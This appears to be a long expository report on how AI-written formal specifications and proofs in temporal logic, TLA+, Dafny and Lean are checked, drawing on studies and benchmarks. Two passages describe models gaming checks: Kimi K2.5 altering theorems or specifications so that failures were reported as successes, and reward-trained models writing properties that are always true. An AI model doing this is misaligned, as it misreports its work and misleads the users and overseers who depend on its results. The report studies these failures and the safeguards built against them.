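Software could choose the examples instead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula. The researchers used it while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it helpful despite their own training in logic, but they did not test this in an experiment. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) reports what engineers at the car supplier Bosch thought of explanations of counterexamples, which are the runs a model checker returns when a system violates its specification. The engineers found the explanations easier to understand than the raw output, but the study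 collected impressions and had no control group. A counterexample also appears only if the system and the specification disagree, so these explanations can't reveal an error that both share.

### Questions that separate two formulas

A more promising approach is to have engineers judge example runs instead of formulas. Suppose a language model has produced both "always(pump implies closed)" and "pump implies closed". A program can find a run on which the two disagree, such as one in which the pump is off at first and then turns on while the valve is open, and show it to the engineer. If the engineer says the run is unacceptable, the program can eliminate the second formula.

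This works only if the right formula is among the candidates. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, therefore start with every formula up to a certain size, sometimes more than five million. Their program removes formulas that contradict the user's answers so far, picks two that remain, and has the user accept or reject a run that satisfies only one of them. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. A weaker candidate requires only that some delivery follow every pickup. The user rejects the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies the weaker formula, so the program removes that formula.

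When the method compared every remaining candidate, it found the right formula for all 36 test specifications. On average, it needed fewer than seven questions after ten initial examples. But the user was a program that always answered correctly. A single wrong answer removes the intended formula, and the delivery example took 16 answers in total. A person who was right 95% of the time, independently on each question, would have a 44% chance of getting all 16 right.

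The size limit is also essential. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) shows that, for some formulas, no finite set of labelled runs can rule out every alternative. For example, "eventually(p)" differs from "p within n steps" only on runs where p first happens after step n. If n is large enough, the two formulas agree on every example the user has labelled.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, tested questions of this kind on people, though for ordinary programs instead of temporal logic. Their tool, Socrates, finds a situation in which the candidate programs behave differently and offers the possible results as multiple-choice answers. For instance, a person might choose whether a table with several rows for the same user should end up with one row per user or one per date. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly.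 They got 64.1% right when they had to write the correct output for a given input, as older tools require.

The gain was largest for tasks with images, where writing the output meant finding every relevant face or object, so part of the gain may come from sparing people tedious work. Socrates needed at least four questions for a typical task. If errors were independent, a student would answer four in a row correctly 61% of the time, compared with 17% for the older kind of question. The tool's perfect score on 157 tasks was measured with a simulated user that made no mistakes.

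Tests can serve the same purpose. In an experiment in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), a tool called TiCoder showed programmers small tests, and they said whether each described what they wanted. The tool then discarded code that conflicted with their answers. With TiCoder, participants were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), the 15 participants, all professional developers, judged the code correctly about twice as often with the tool.

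Two recent systems bring such questions to signal temporal logic. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes showing users several candidate formulas with the path a robot would take under each. *ClarifySTL* (2026) translates candidate formulas back into English, then has a language model compare them and ask the user about an ambiguous phrase. Human evaluators judged whether its questions were clear and correct, which is a weaker test than checking whether users' answers lead to the right formula.

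### From a game to an engineering team

The 45% figure from the capture-the-flag experiment does not estimate how often engineers misjudge a specification for an aircraft. Most participants had no training, all were new to the task, and each worked alone for a single session. A certified project has specialists who know the system, several rounds of review, and tests of the finished product.

Experts who review specifications for programs seem to catch most errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human reviewers found 12 of 14 known specification errors in a set of test problems. For 9 of them, somebody had already completed a proof against the wrong statement, and the proof had not revealed the error. The reviewers' true success rate may be lower, because the total leaves out any errors that nobody found.

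A second reader can catch errors that the first misses. For *VeriContest* (2026), specialists with at least five years' experience in computer science worked in pairs, and each recorded a verdict with a written reason. They disagreed about 13 of 1,006 preconditions, which state what a program may assume about its input. All 13 needed correction, so in each case one of the two experts would have let an error through. Experts can also miss the same error. *Intent Formalization* describes a case in which expert reviewers labelled a specification "strong" although it was incomplete. The specification was for finding the common elements of two lists, and the corrected version replaced a one-way implication with one that held in both directions.

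Checking specifications is in some ways harder in industry than in the game. Real specifications are longer, and nobody can state the intended behaviour as exactly as "win the game". The Bosch engineers reported difficulty with formal notation and with interpreting verification results. Errors are also rarer than in the experiment, where half of the specifications were invalid. A reviewer who has approved 50 correct formulas in a row may read the next one less carefully, and this could get worse as language models make fewer errors.

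Technical training does not remove the main difficulty either. The engineers who approved the A320's landing condition presumably understood every term in it, but they also needed to imagine a landing like the one at Warsaw. Hurley and colleagues suggest studying whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, are better at imagining such cases than experts in logic. An engineering team could test its reviewers by adding deliberately wrong formulas to a review and counting how many they reject.

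## Models of distributed systems written in TLA+

In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network. Faults may appear only when messages arrive in a particular order, so ordinary tests often miss them. A common language for specifying these systems is TLA+, which extends the Temporal Logic of Actions. The specifications can run to hundreds of lines. Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2015 that TLA+ had helped them find subtle bugs in the storage services DynamoDB and S3.

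### A standby server that never takes over

Suppose a database runs on server A, with server B as a standby. B regularly sends A a message, and if A misses three replies in a row, B takes over as leader. Two leaders at once could accept conflicting data, so that must never happen. A language model writes:

```
Init      ==  leaders = {"A"} /\ missed = 0

Reply     ==  missed' = 0 /\ leaders' = leaders
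Miss      ==  missed < 3 /\ missed' = missed + 1 /\ leaders' = leaders
TakeOver  ==  missed > 3 /\ leaders' = leaders \cup {"B"} /\ missed' = missed
Next      ==  Reply \/ Miss \/ TakeOver

NoClash   ==  ("B" \in leaders) => ("A" \notin leaders)
```

Here `==` defines a name, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `=>` means "implies", and `\cup` joins two sets. An apostrophe marks a value after the step.

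`Init` gives the starting state, and `Next` lists the steps the system may take. `NoClash` is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. A specification can also contain temporal properties, which are about whole runs, for example that B eventually leads if A stops replying for good.

Two tools check a TLA+ specification. The parser SANY tests whether it is well-formed by checking the grammar and looking for undefined names. The model checker TLC searches all reachable states for a violation. A configuration file sets which properties TLC checks and how large a system it builds, such as one with three servers. The result is exact for three servers, but TLC will miss a fault that needs a fourth.

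TLC accepts the specification above because B can never take over. `Miss` stops counting at 3, but `TakeOver` requires more than 3. TLC therefore finds only four reachable states, with counts from 0 to 3, and A is the sole leader in all of them. Correcting `> 3` to `= 3` makes the takeover possible and exposes a design flaw that the wrong number had hidden. TLC then returns a run in which B takes over after three missed replies and there are two leaders, because A was only slow and nothing made it step down.

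### Replacing part of the property

An engineer can detect this kind of vacuous pass with a few more runs of the model checker. The engineer replaces one part of the property with "true", then with "false", and checks both versions. If the results are the same, that part made no difference and the original pass was vacuous.

When "false" replaces the right side of `NoClash`, the property becomes "B leads implies false", which means that B never leads. The table shows the results for three versions of the takeover step. (With "true" on the right side, the property passes in every row.)

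| Takeover step | `NoClash` | `NoClash` with "false" on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Can never occur | passes | passes |
| Can occur, and A stays leader | fails | fails |
| Can occur, and A stops being leader | passes | fails |

The third row shows the desired result. `NoClash` holds, and the stricter version fails because B takes over at some point. In the first row the stricter version also passes, so `NoClash` holds only because its condition never arises.

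Whether this test works depends on how the property is written. `Cardinality(leaders) <= 1`, meaning "there is at most one leader", is equivalent to `NoClash` in this system, but it has no left and right side to replace separately. Replacing the whole comparison with "false" makes the property fail in the starting state, so the test gives no warning even though the takeover is still impossible. TLC can also report which steps occurred during its search, which would show that `TakeOver` never did, however the property was written.

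Ilan Beer and colleagues developed vacuity detection for hardware designs at IBM. They reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The figure comes from their experience, not a controlled study. People wrote these specifications, so the rate for a language model could differ.

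Some properties are vacuous whatever system they describe. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the properties that can be simplified without changing their meaning. Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal specification, gives a similar example in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), from a project with AI-written specifications in TLA+ and a related language, Alloy. The Alloy file defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned data or the data has a signature. It then asserts that an import is not allowed if the policy forbids unsigned data and the data has no signature. This follows from the definition, so checking it could reveal nothing about the system. The file also did not compile, so nobody can have run the check.

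### Changing the model of the system

Unlike vacuity detection, which alters the property, a second test called mutation alters the system model. The engineer makes a small change to the model, such as a different number, starting value or condition for a step, and runs TLC again. If the model still passes after a harmful change, the properties do not cover that part of the model.

In the standby example, changing `> 3` to `>= 3` makes TLC report two leaders. No change to what `TakeOver` does to the set of leaders affects the result, which suggests the step never occurs. But some changes pass because they are harmless. Lowering the limit in `Miss` from 3 to 2 leaves A as the only leader, which no property should forbid. Someone therefore has to inspect the changes TLC accepted.

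Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, mutated the property instead. They trained a 20-billion-parameter language model to write TLA+, using TLC's verdicts as the reward. A model trained this way could learn to write properties like `TypeOK == TRUE`, which TLC accepts for any system. To earn the top grade, a specification therefore had to pass TLC and then fail after a program randomly altered its property. The trained model's specifications passed TLC on 9 of 30 problems, and all nine earned the top grade.

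This rules out properties that are always true, but not weak ones. For a counter that runs from 0 to N, the property "the count is between 0 and N" fails if the 0 is changed to a 1, so it can get the top grade even though it checks very little of what the counter is for. The grade also depends on which change the program picks at random. If it negated "there is at most one leader", TLC would find a violation in the starting state and the faulty standby specification would get full credit. If it changed "at most" to "at least", the altered property would pass and the specification would get no credit.

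A property can pass both tests and still only repeat the model. In the TLA+ part of Wayne's example, a single step records that the system has detected a malicious payload and sets the decision to "block". The property requires the decision to be "block" whenever the system has detected such a payload. The step does occur, so the property is not vacuous, and changing "block" to "allow" in the step would make TLC report a violation. But the property checks little more than that the author did not forget a line. Wayne finds such properties in almost every AI-written specification, and argues that the real value of these methods is in checking properties that can fail because of bad timing or events several steps apart. Specifications of single programs can be weak in the same way.

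These tests also cannot show that the specification describes the wrong system, because they use only what is in the specification. Suppose the real server B can restart and forget how many replies A has missed. If the specification has no step for a restart, changing `NoClash` or making a small change to an existing step is unlikely to reveal the omission.

### Thirty models and 26 specifications

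*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first broad test of whether language models can write TLA+ from ordinary language. Bisharat and colleagues collected 205 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples and used 26 for testing. They gave 25 open models the comments from each test specification and asked for the TLA+ in four ways, each of which produced 650 outputs.

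| Prompting method | What the model received besides the comments | Parsed, of 650 | Passed TLC, of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | three worked examples | 173 | 0 |
| Progressive | three worked examples and guidance on each part | 162 | 56 |
| Fill in the middle | the beginning and end of the correct file | 92 | 0 |
| Half completion | the first half of the correct file | 80 | 0 |

The study's headline success rates are 26.6% for parsing and 8.6% for passing TLC. These come from different rows of its table, and both are averages over language models of very different quality. With few-shot prompting, the best open model's output parsed 23 times out of 26. The study tested five commercial models with few-shot prompting only. The best of these was GPT-5, whose output parsed all 26 times and passed TLC 7 times.

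The zeros in the table are mostly due to the test set-up rather than the models. Bisharat and colleagues attribute 97% to 99% of the TLC failures in those three rows to set-up problems, such as module files that TLC could not find and conflicts over the directories where it stores states. They count all 650 outputs in each of these rows as TLC failures, although most had not parsed and so should never have reached TLC. The results therefore don't show that progressive prompting works better than the other methods. The models were fairly old by the time the study appeared, and most were open models that people can run on their own machines.

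The study sorts recurring errors into five types. Models wrote mathematical symbols such as ∧ where SANY requires `/\`. They used syntax from other languages, most often semicolons, which appeared in 12.6% of the files from progressive prompting. Some left their reasoning in the file, and QwQ did so in every output under both completion methods. Models also produced output of the wrong length, on average 3.5 times as long as the missing half of a file. Finally, they made structural errors, such as leaving out the row of equals signs that must end a module.

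Bisharat and colleagues call all five types hallucinations, but most are plain errors of form that SANY rejects and a clean-up program could often repair. The word better fits invented operators, which the study compares with invented package names in one sentence but does not count.

Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (October 2026) pointed out in *ALIAS* that SANY can return the exit code for success even after finding an undefined operator, so a test script that checks only the exit code can miss the error. In their test, Claude Opus 4.8's specifications parsed 80.4% of the time, but such a script would have reported 93.3%.

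### What the passing specifications did

The June study did not check whether its 56 TLC passes were trivial. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, checked for trivial passes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote 100 specifications from descriptions, and 30 of the 300 passed TLC. Nine of the 30 never left their starting state, although the system they were supposed to describe did. Another nine checked only types, for example that a counter holds a number. The remaining 12, or 4% of all outputs, changed state and checked more than types.

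The 10% pass rate also understates the models' performance in one respect. TLC looks up properties and constants by the names in the configuration file, which the models did not have. Most failures were well-formed specifications with the wrong names. When the models received the names, the pass rate rose to 18.7%.

The study's lowest figure, 1.7%, is harder to interpret. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each checked invariant with `TRUE` and counted a specification as meaningful only if TLC then reported a failure. But a system that meets a requirement should also meet a weaker one, so this test provides little evidence of whether the original property was useful.

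*ALIAS* avoids both problems by comparing the generated specification's behaviour with that of a reference specification written by a person. A program matches the variables of the two specifications, then uses TLC to check in both directions. Every run of the generated specification must be possible in the reference and satisfy the reference's own properties, so writing `TypeOK == TRUE` doesn't help it pass. Every run of the reference must also satisfy the generated specification's rules for initial states and steps, so a specification that never changes state fails. Bisharat and colleagues tested the program on 105 mutated reference models, and it rejected all of them.

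On the 90 tasks this method could grade, Opus 4.8 was right 38.4% of the time and GPT-5 10.9%. These figures may be slightly low, because the program rejects a correct specification if it uses a different number of variables than the reference. Like the equivalence check for PDDL problems, the method works only where a correct reference already exists.

### Models of code that already exists

If the system already exists, its recorded behaviour can take the place of a reference specification. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, gave language models the source code of eleven real systems and a list of the actions to describe. The benchmark measures four things:

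1. whether SANY accepts the specification
2. what share of its steps occur without errors when TLC explores it
3. whether it permits what the real system did in recorded runs
4. what share of a given list of properties it satisfies

The second measure would reveal a step like `TakeOver` that never occurs. The last two measures are both needed because a specification that permitted every possible step would agree with any recording, and one that never left its initial state would satisfy every safety property that held there. The benchmark supplies the properties, so a model cannot make them easier to satisfy, although another language model has to translate them into the names each specification uses.

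In 2025, models did well on the simplest system, a lock of about 200 lines that lets one thread at a time use a resource. They did badly on Etcd, a database whose servers keep their copies consistent through a protocol called Raft. When the models wrote a specification directly from Etcd's source code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the third measure, where it scored 7.7%. Cheng and colleagues took the best of five attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, the kind that would require the standby server to take over eventually.

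The benchmark's team reported on eleven newer models in a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the averages were only about 46% for agreement with recorded runs and 41% for the properties. Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on the properties.

Many of the errors came from textbooks. When asked for a specification of Etcd, Claude had once produced essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about Etcd in it. A specification of ZooKeeper, which coordinates other distributed systems, had a subtler error of the same kind. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's specification instead added each new vote to the old ones, a common pattern in textbooks. After a server changed its vote, the specification held two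 votes from it where the real system held one, so a later step that counted votes could give the wrong result.

SANY and TLC would not report an error in such a specification, which may describe some other system well. It is a hallucination in the sense used here because it presents the textbook's rules as ZooKeeper's. Vacuity detection and mutation would probably miss it too, since its steps occur and its properties can fail. Comparing it with the recordings exposed the error because the recorded state contained one vote.

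Agents that can read the code and run the tools do much better. Specula, an agent that the same team is building for TLA+, gets full marks on all the current tasks for agreement with the recordings and for the properties. Those marks cover only what the real systems did while being recorded. In one benchmark run, a lock never used one of its ways of granting access, so the recording contained nothing to compare with that step of the specification.

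## Programs proved correct against a specification written by a model

A proof about a single program can cover every input, however large, while a TLC check covers only a system of fixed size. Language models can now write such proofs for almost any small program, so a proof's value increasingly depends on the specification, which models also write.

### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

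A program's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that removes the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the new list is one item shorter, the items before position k are unchanged, and each later item has moved one place toward the front.

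Three widely used languages for such proofs are Dafny, Verus (for programs written in Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus do much of the work automatically. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and has an SMT solver check that they always hold (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023, *Clover*). For each loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a program that searches a list for its largest number, the invariant is that the current candidate occurs in the list and is at least as large as every number seen so far. If this is true before the first pass and every pass preserves it, it is true at the end, when the program has seen the whole list.

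In Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This means nobody has to trust the proof's author, but someone still has to make sure that the theorem is the original one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers then had a program compare the parts that were supposed to stay unchanged with the original file. The public proving service described in *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison before it returns any proof.

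### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

Suppose that a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a language model writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The postcondition, on the line that begins with `ensures`, requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. The program returns an empty list whatever its input. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the postcondition is trivially true and Dafny proves the program correct.

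The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

Dafny now rejects the program because it fails for every input except an empty list. The model could get the program accepted again by adding the precondition `requires |input| == 0`, which limits it to empty lists. A precondition that is too strong makes the whole specification too weak, as overly strong assumptions do in controller synthesis.

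The table compares the two specifications on the input [3,1,2], with the correct output and six wrong ones.

| Output for [3,1,2] | "Sorted" | "Sorted, with the same numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3], correct | accepts | accepts |
| [3,1,2], unchanged | rejects | rejects |
| [3,2,1], in reverse order | rejects | rejects |
| [], empty | accepts | rejects |
| [1,2], a number lost | accepts | rejects |
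| [1,2,2], a number replaced | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,2,3], a number repeated | accepts | rejects |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

### Sound and complete specifications

*Intent Formalization*, by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, judges specifications by two properties. A specification is sound if it never rejects a correct output, and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Both specifications in the table are sound, as far as this one input shows, but the first is far from complete.

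Tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output, can estimate both properties before anyone has written the program. A specification is sound on the tests if it accepts all of them. To estimate completeness, a separate program changes the correct outputs in various ways and calculates the percentage of altered outputs that the specification rejects. The results are 33% and 100% for the two specifications above.

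These estimates depend heavily on the tests. If the wrong outputs had been the five other orders of 1, 2 and 3, the first specification would have rejected them all and scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Soundness can be overestimated too. A specification requiring each number to be larger than the one before passes a test on the input [3,1,2], because it accepts the correct output, [1,2,3]. But it rejects [1,2,2], the correct output for [2,1,2].

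Attempting a proof usually exposes a specification that rejects correct outputs, because a correct program can't satisfy it. The attempt doesn't reveal that a specification is incomplete, because missing requirements only make the proof easier. Experts had labelled the "common elements" specification "strong", but an automated completeness check found that it was incomplete. The empty list satisfied it, just as the empty list satisfies "sorted".

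Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits every correct program. Lahiri uses the two terms the other way around.

### Comparing the code, the specification and the description

Clover was an early attempt to catch weak specifications automatically. It takes a program, its formal specification and a description in ordinary language, and checks each against the other two. That makes three pairs, each tested in both directions:

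- Dafny proves that the program meets the specification.
- In the other five checks, GPT-4 reads one of the three texts and writes a new version of another, and Clover tests whether the new version is equivalent to the original.

Clover compares two specifications by having Dafny prove that they are equivalent, two programs by running both on five inputs, and two descriptions by asking GPT-4. It accepts a program only if all six of its checks succeed.

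Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty variants of each, all of which Dafny accepted. Clover rejected all 240 variants. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 with ten attempts at each check. It also found six errors in an existing human-written collection, including one postcondition that was too weak.

The individual checks were less reliable than all of them combined. In the check designed to catch weak specifications, GPT-4 wrote a program from the specification alone, and Clover compared it with the original program. This check rejected 26 of the 60 variants in which only the specification had been weakened, or 16 when GPT-4 had ten tries. It probably missed the others because GPT-4 guessed what the author wanted. Given only "the output is sorted", a language model will probably write an ordinary sorting program, not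 one that returns an empty list. The best check caught all 60 variants. In that check, GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the description, and Dafny compared it with the old one. When GPT-4 itself compared two descriptions, it often failed to notice that one left something out.

Clover also can't detect an error that all three texts share, such as a misstatement of what the user wants. Sun and colleagues did not test such cases. They required every description to be precise enough to determine a single output for each input, and users' requests are often less precise than that.

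### Proofs in 2025 and 2026

VERINA separately tests how well models write programs, specifications and proofs. It consists of 189 tasks in Lean, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests (typically 5 correct outputs and 12 wrong inputs or outputs). To grade a model's specification, an evaluator tries to prove how that specification relates to the reference specification, and uses the tests if it can't.

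OpenAI's o3 was the best general model when the benchmark appeared in 2025. It wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks and a specification that passed the evaluation for 52.3%, but its proofs succeeded only 4.9% of the time. Ye and colleagues concluded that proof was the main bottleneck.

In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Harmonic reported in December 2025 that its system Aristotle had proved 160 of the 189 programs correct and shown that 23 did not meet their specifications. One of the 23 picks the most frequent numbers in a list. Its postcondition also fixed an order for numbers that occur equally often. Aristotle found a list of five numbers on which the program did not follow that order, a failure Harmonic blames on the postcondition.

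People have since corrected some of VERINA's errors. In November 2026, Ganguly and colleagues' service proved 188 of the 189 programs correct and showed that the remaining theorem was false because its specification lacked a necessary precondition. The service uses a freely available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without special training. Each task cost an average of about six cents at list prices, including failed attempts, and half of the solved tasks took 19 minutes or less.

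These two results concern proofs only, because VERINA supplied the programs and specifications. They do not update o3's 52.3% for writing specifications.

The vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, covers Dafny, Verus and Lean. It supplies the specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the original results for three of its Lean collections. At least one of nine models solved 12.9% of the tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, 25.4% of those taken from VERINA, and 44.2% of a set translated from Verus. Current systems would probably score far higher. On AlgoVeri, which also supplies only the specification, Ganguly and colleagues' service solved all 77 tasks, whereas general models and specialized provers in earlier studies had solved at most 23.4%.

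*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents have also proved every theorem for every problem in VeriContest, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Pairs of experts had reviewed that benchmark's preconditions. The developers do not yet know how well the result carries over to their customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

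### CLEVER and its faulty reference specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about specifications than VERINA. It contains reference specifications in Lean for 161 short programming tasks. A model reads a task's description, writes its own specification, and must prove that specification equivalent to the hidden reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025, no model completed every step for more than one task, which was to add two numbers.

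Sosso and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with coding agents built on three newer models. The table compares the best results at each stage.

| Stage | Best in 2025, of 161 | Best in 2026, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 | 67 |
| Specification judged a valid reading of the description | not measured | 159 |
| Program proved correct against the reference | 14 | 105 |
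| Equivalent specification and correct program | 1 | 59 |

The gap between 67 and 159 is mainly due to errors in the reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. People wrote these specifications, spending an average of 25 minutes on each, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review.

The most common error in how the references used Lean, found in 15 tasks, was to write "the input is valid *and* the output is right" instead of "*if* the input is valid, the output is right". This is the same mistake as in always(pump and closed), and it means that no output can satisfy the specification when the input is invalid. Another 12 references lacked parentheses, so Lean grouped the conditions wrongly. In 21 tasks, the reference described the wrong behaviour. The few errors in the specifications by Claude Opus 4.6,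 the strongest of the three models, were mostly missing conditions, like the one in the sorting example.

The figure of 159 is less certain than the others, because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid. The researchers inspected Claude's work and found its judgements sound. GPT-5.4 and Kimi independently found the reference faulty in nearly all the tasks where Claude had.

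Claude proved a program correct in 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or a faulty supporting definition. The agents could see the reference while writing the program, so they could satisfy it even where it contradicted the description. Claude's proofs succeeded in 13 of the 17 tasks where the error made the reference too weak, but in only 21 of the other 64, so trying to prove programs correct is a poor way to find weak specifications.

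An equivalence proof can also mislead. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. This is trivially true when no program can satisfy either specification, and Claude proved two such equivalences.

In the experiment closest to real use, the models worked without a reference specification. Each model wrote its own specification, then wrote a program and proved it correct against that specification. The table shows the runs in which the models had guidelines and example tests.

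| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs proved correct, of 161 | 148 | 142 | 119 |
| Specification also judged valid | 145 | 128 | 95 |
| Proved, but specification not confirmed as valid | 3 (2%) | 14 (10%) | 24 (20%) |

Some specifications in the last row may have been right, because the row includes cases where the model ran out of time before reaching a verdict. Lean's kernel accepted all the proofs, so a user who looked only at the proofs could not have told the models apart. The tasks are short and familiar, and a model would have more chances to leave something out with a larger program.

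### Formalising what the user wants

In another 13 CLEVER tasks, the reference was acceptable but the models' interpretation of the description was different and equally defensible, and no proof can decide between the two. For example, one task requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without specifying whether "3" is acceptable for March.

Lahiri calls the wider problem intent formalisation, meaning the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) traces the idea to TiCoder, the tool that shows programmers small tests. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one user may expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another may expect [1,3,4], which drops every repeated number. Language models typically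 write a program that produces the first output. If the user wanted the second, a single test with the expected output would expose the mistake, and so would the postcondition that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.

Lahiri arranges specifications on a scale. Single tests are at one end, followed by conditions that a computer checks each time the program runs, and then by full logical specifications that need a proof. Specialized languages are at the other end, where the specification is detailed enough to generate the program automatically. 3DGen, which uses such a language, reads descriptions of network formats and has produced verified programs for 20 of them.

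A user can choose a point on this scale according to how much depends on the program. At every point, only the user can say whether the specification is right, so Lahiri suggests asking the user about cases where plausible programs behave differently, as TiCoder does.

### Partial specifications in layers

In FVAPPS, a collection of 4,715 Lean problems by Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta, a language model wrote properties that a correct program should have. These properties usually don't describe the whole task, so a program can be proved to satisfy them and still be wrong.

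In one problem, a candidate wants every voter's support at the lowest cost. The candidate can pay a voter, or win that voter for free once enough others have joined. Four theorems state that the cost is never negative, that it never exceeds the total of all payments, that it is zero if no voter needs persuading, and that it is zero in one specific such case. Thakur and colleagues point out that a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four. The problem also comes with three tests whose answers are 8, 0 and 7, so running the program on them would expose the error.

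*Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS* reports a small experiment on how many wrong programs such properties catch. The experimenter collected programs that compiled but failed hidden tests, then ran each on random inputs to look for a violation of a stated property. This exposed 37 of 60 wrong programs by GPT-4o and 29 of 58 by DeepSeek V3. At least one of the 37 was flagged for the wrong reason, because the property it violated concerned negative numbers, which the task excluded.

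The post proposes several layers of specification. The first would contain simple properties that a computer can test in seconds and that are likely to be easier to prove. Later layers would come closer to a complete specification. A program like the one that always returns 0 could pass the first layer but should fail a later one.

One view is that the later layers are rarely worth the effort because partial specifications already remove most of the serious faults. The most feared faults, such as a program overwriting memory it does not own or losing a customer's records, are often easier to describe than everything the program should do. Models have also written single conditions correctly more reliably than full specifications, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a 2025 review by Beg, O’Donoghue and Monahan of work with older models.

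The available numbers support a weaker claim. The FVAPPS properties caught between half and two thirds of the incorrect programs. *Intent Formalization* describes a set of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, of which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. Neither experiment classified the bugs by severity, so the view remains untested for serious faults. The view is most convincing where an engineer has chosen the properties because of a particular danger. Properties that a model happened to generate offer less protection, and it is misleading to call a program "proved correct" if it meets only those.

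### A correct proof of an easier theorem

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a conjecture into Lean. In late 2025, Aristotle proved a statement of Erdős problem 124. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, provided that the bases are not too large.

Stefan Burr, Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li had published a hard version of this conjecture in 1996. It requires the bases to have no common factor and excludes the smallest powers, so 3 contributes 3, 9, 27 and so on, or starts at a higher power. The statement that Aristotle proved also allowed the zeroth power, which is 1 for every base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, this provides three 1s to fill gaps. For example, 5 is 4 + 1 and 6 is 4 + 1 + 1, but neither is a sum of distinct powers if the 1s are excluded.

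Lean accepted the proof, which was correct but settled only an easier version of the problem, leaving the 1996 conjecture open. The mismatch predates the Lean formalization, because Erdős later stated the problem without all the stricter conditions, and it is unclear which version he had in mind.

A formal statement can also be much harder than the intended task. One CLEVER problem asks for a program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program is a few lines long. But the specification requires it to finish for every starting number, so proving the program correct would require proving the Collatz conjecture, which was still unproved when Thakur and colleagues wrote the benchmark.

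## Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Companies now use chatbots to answer questions about rules that exist only as ordinary text, such as a refund policy or an employee handbook. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool for checking the answers, called Automated Reasoning checks. It became generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. Language models translate the company's document into logical rules and each chatbot answer into a formula. An SMT solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

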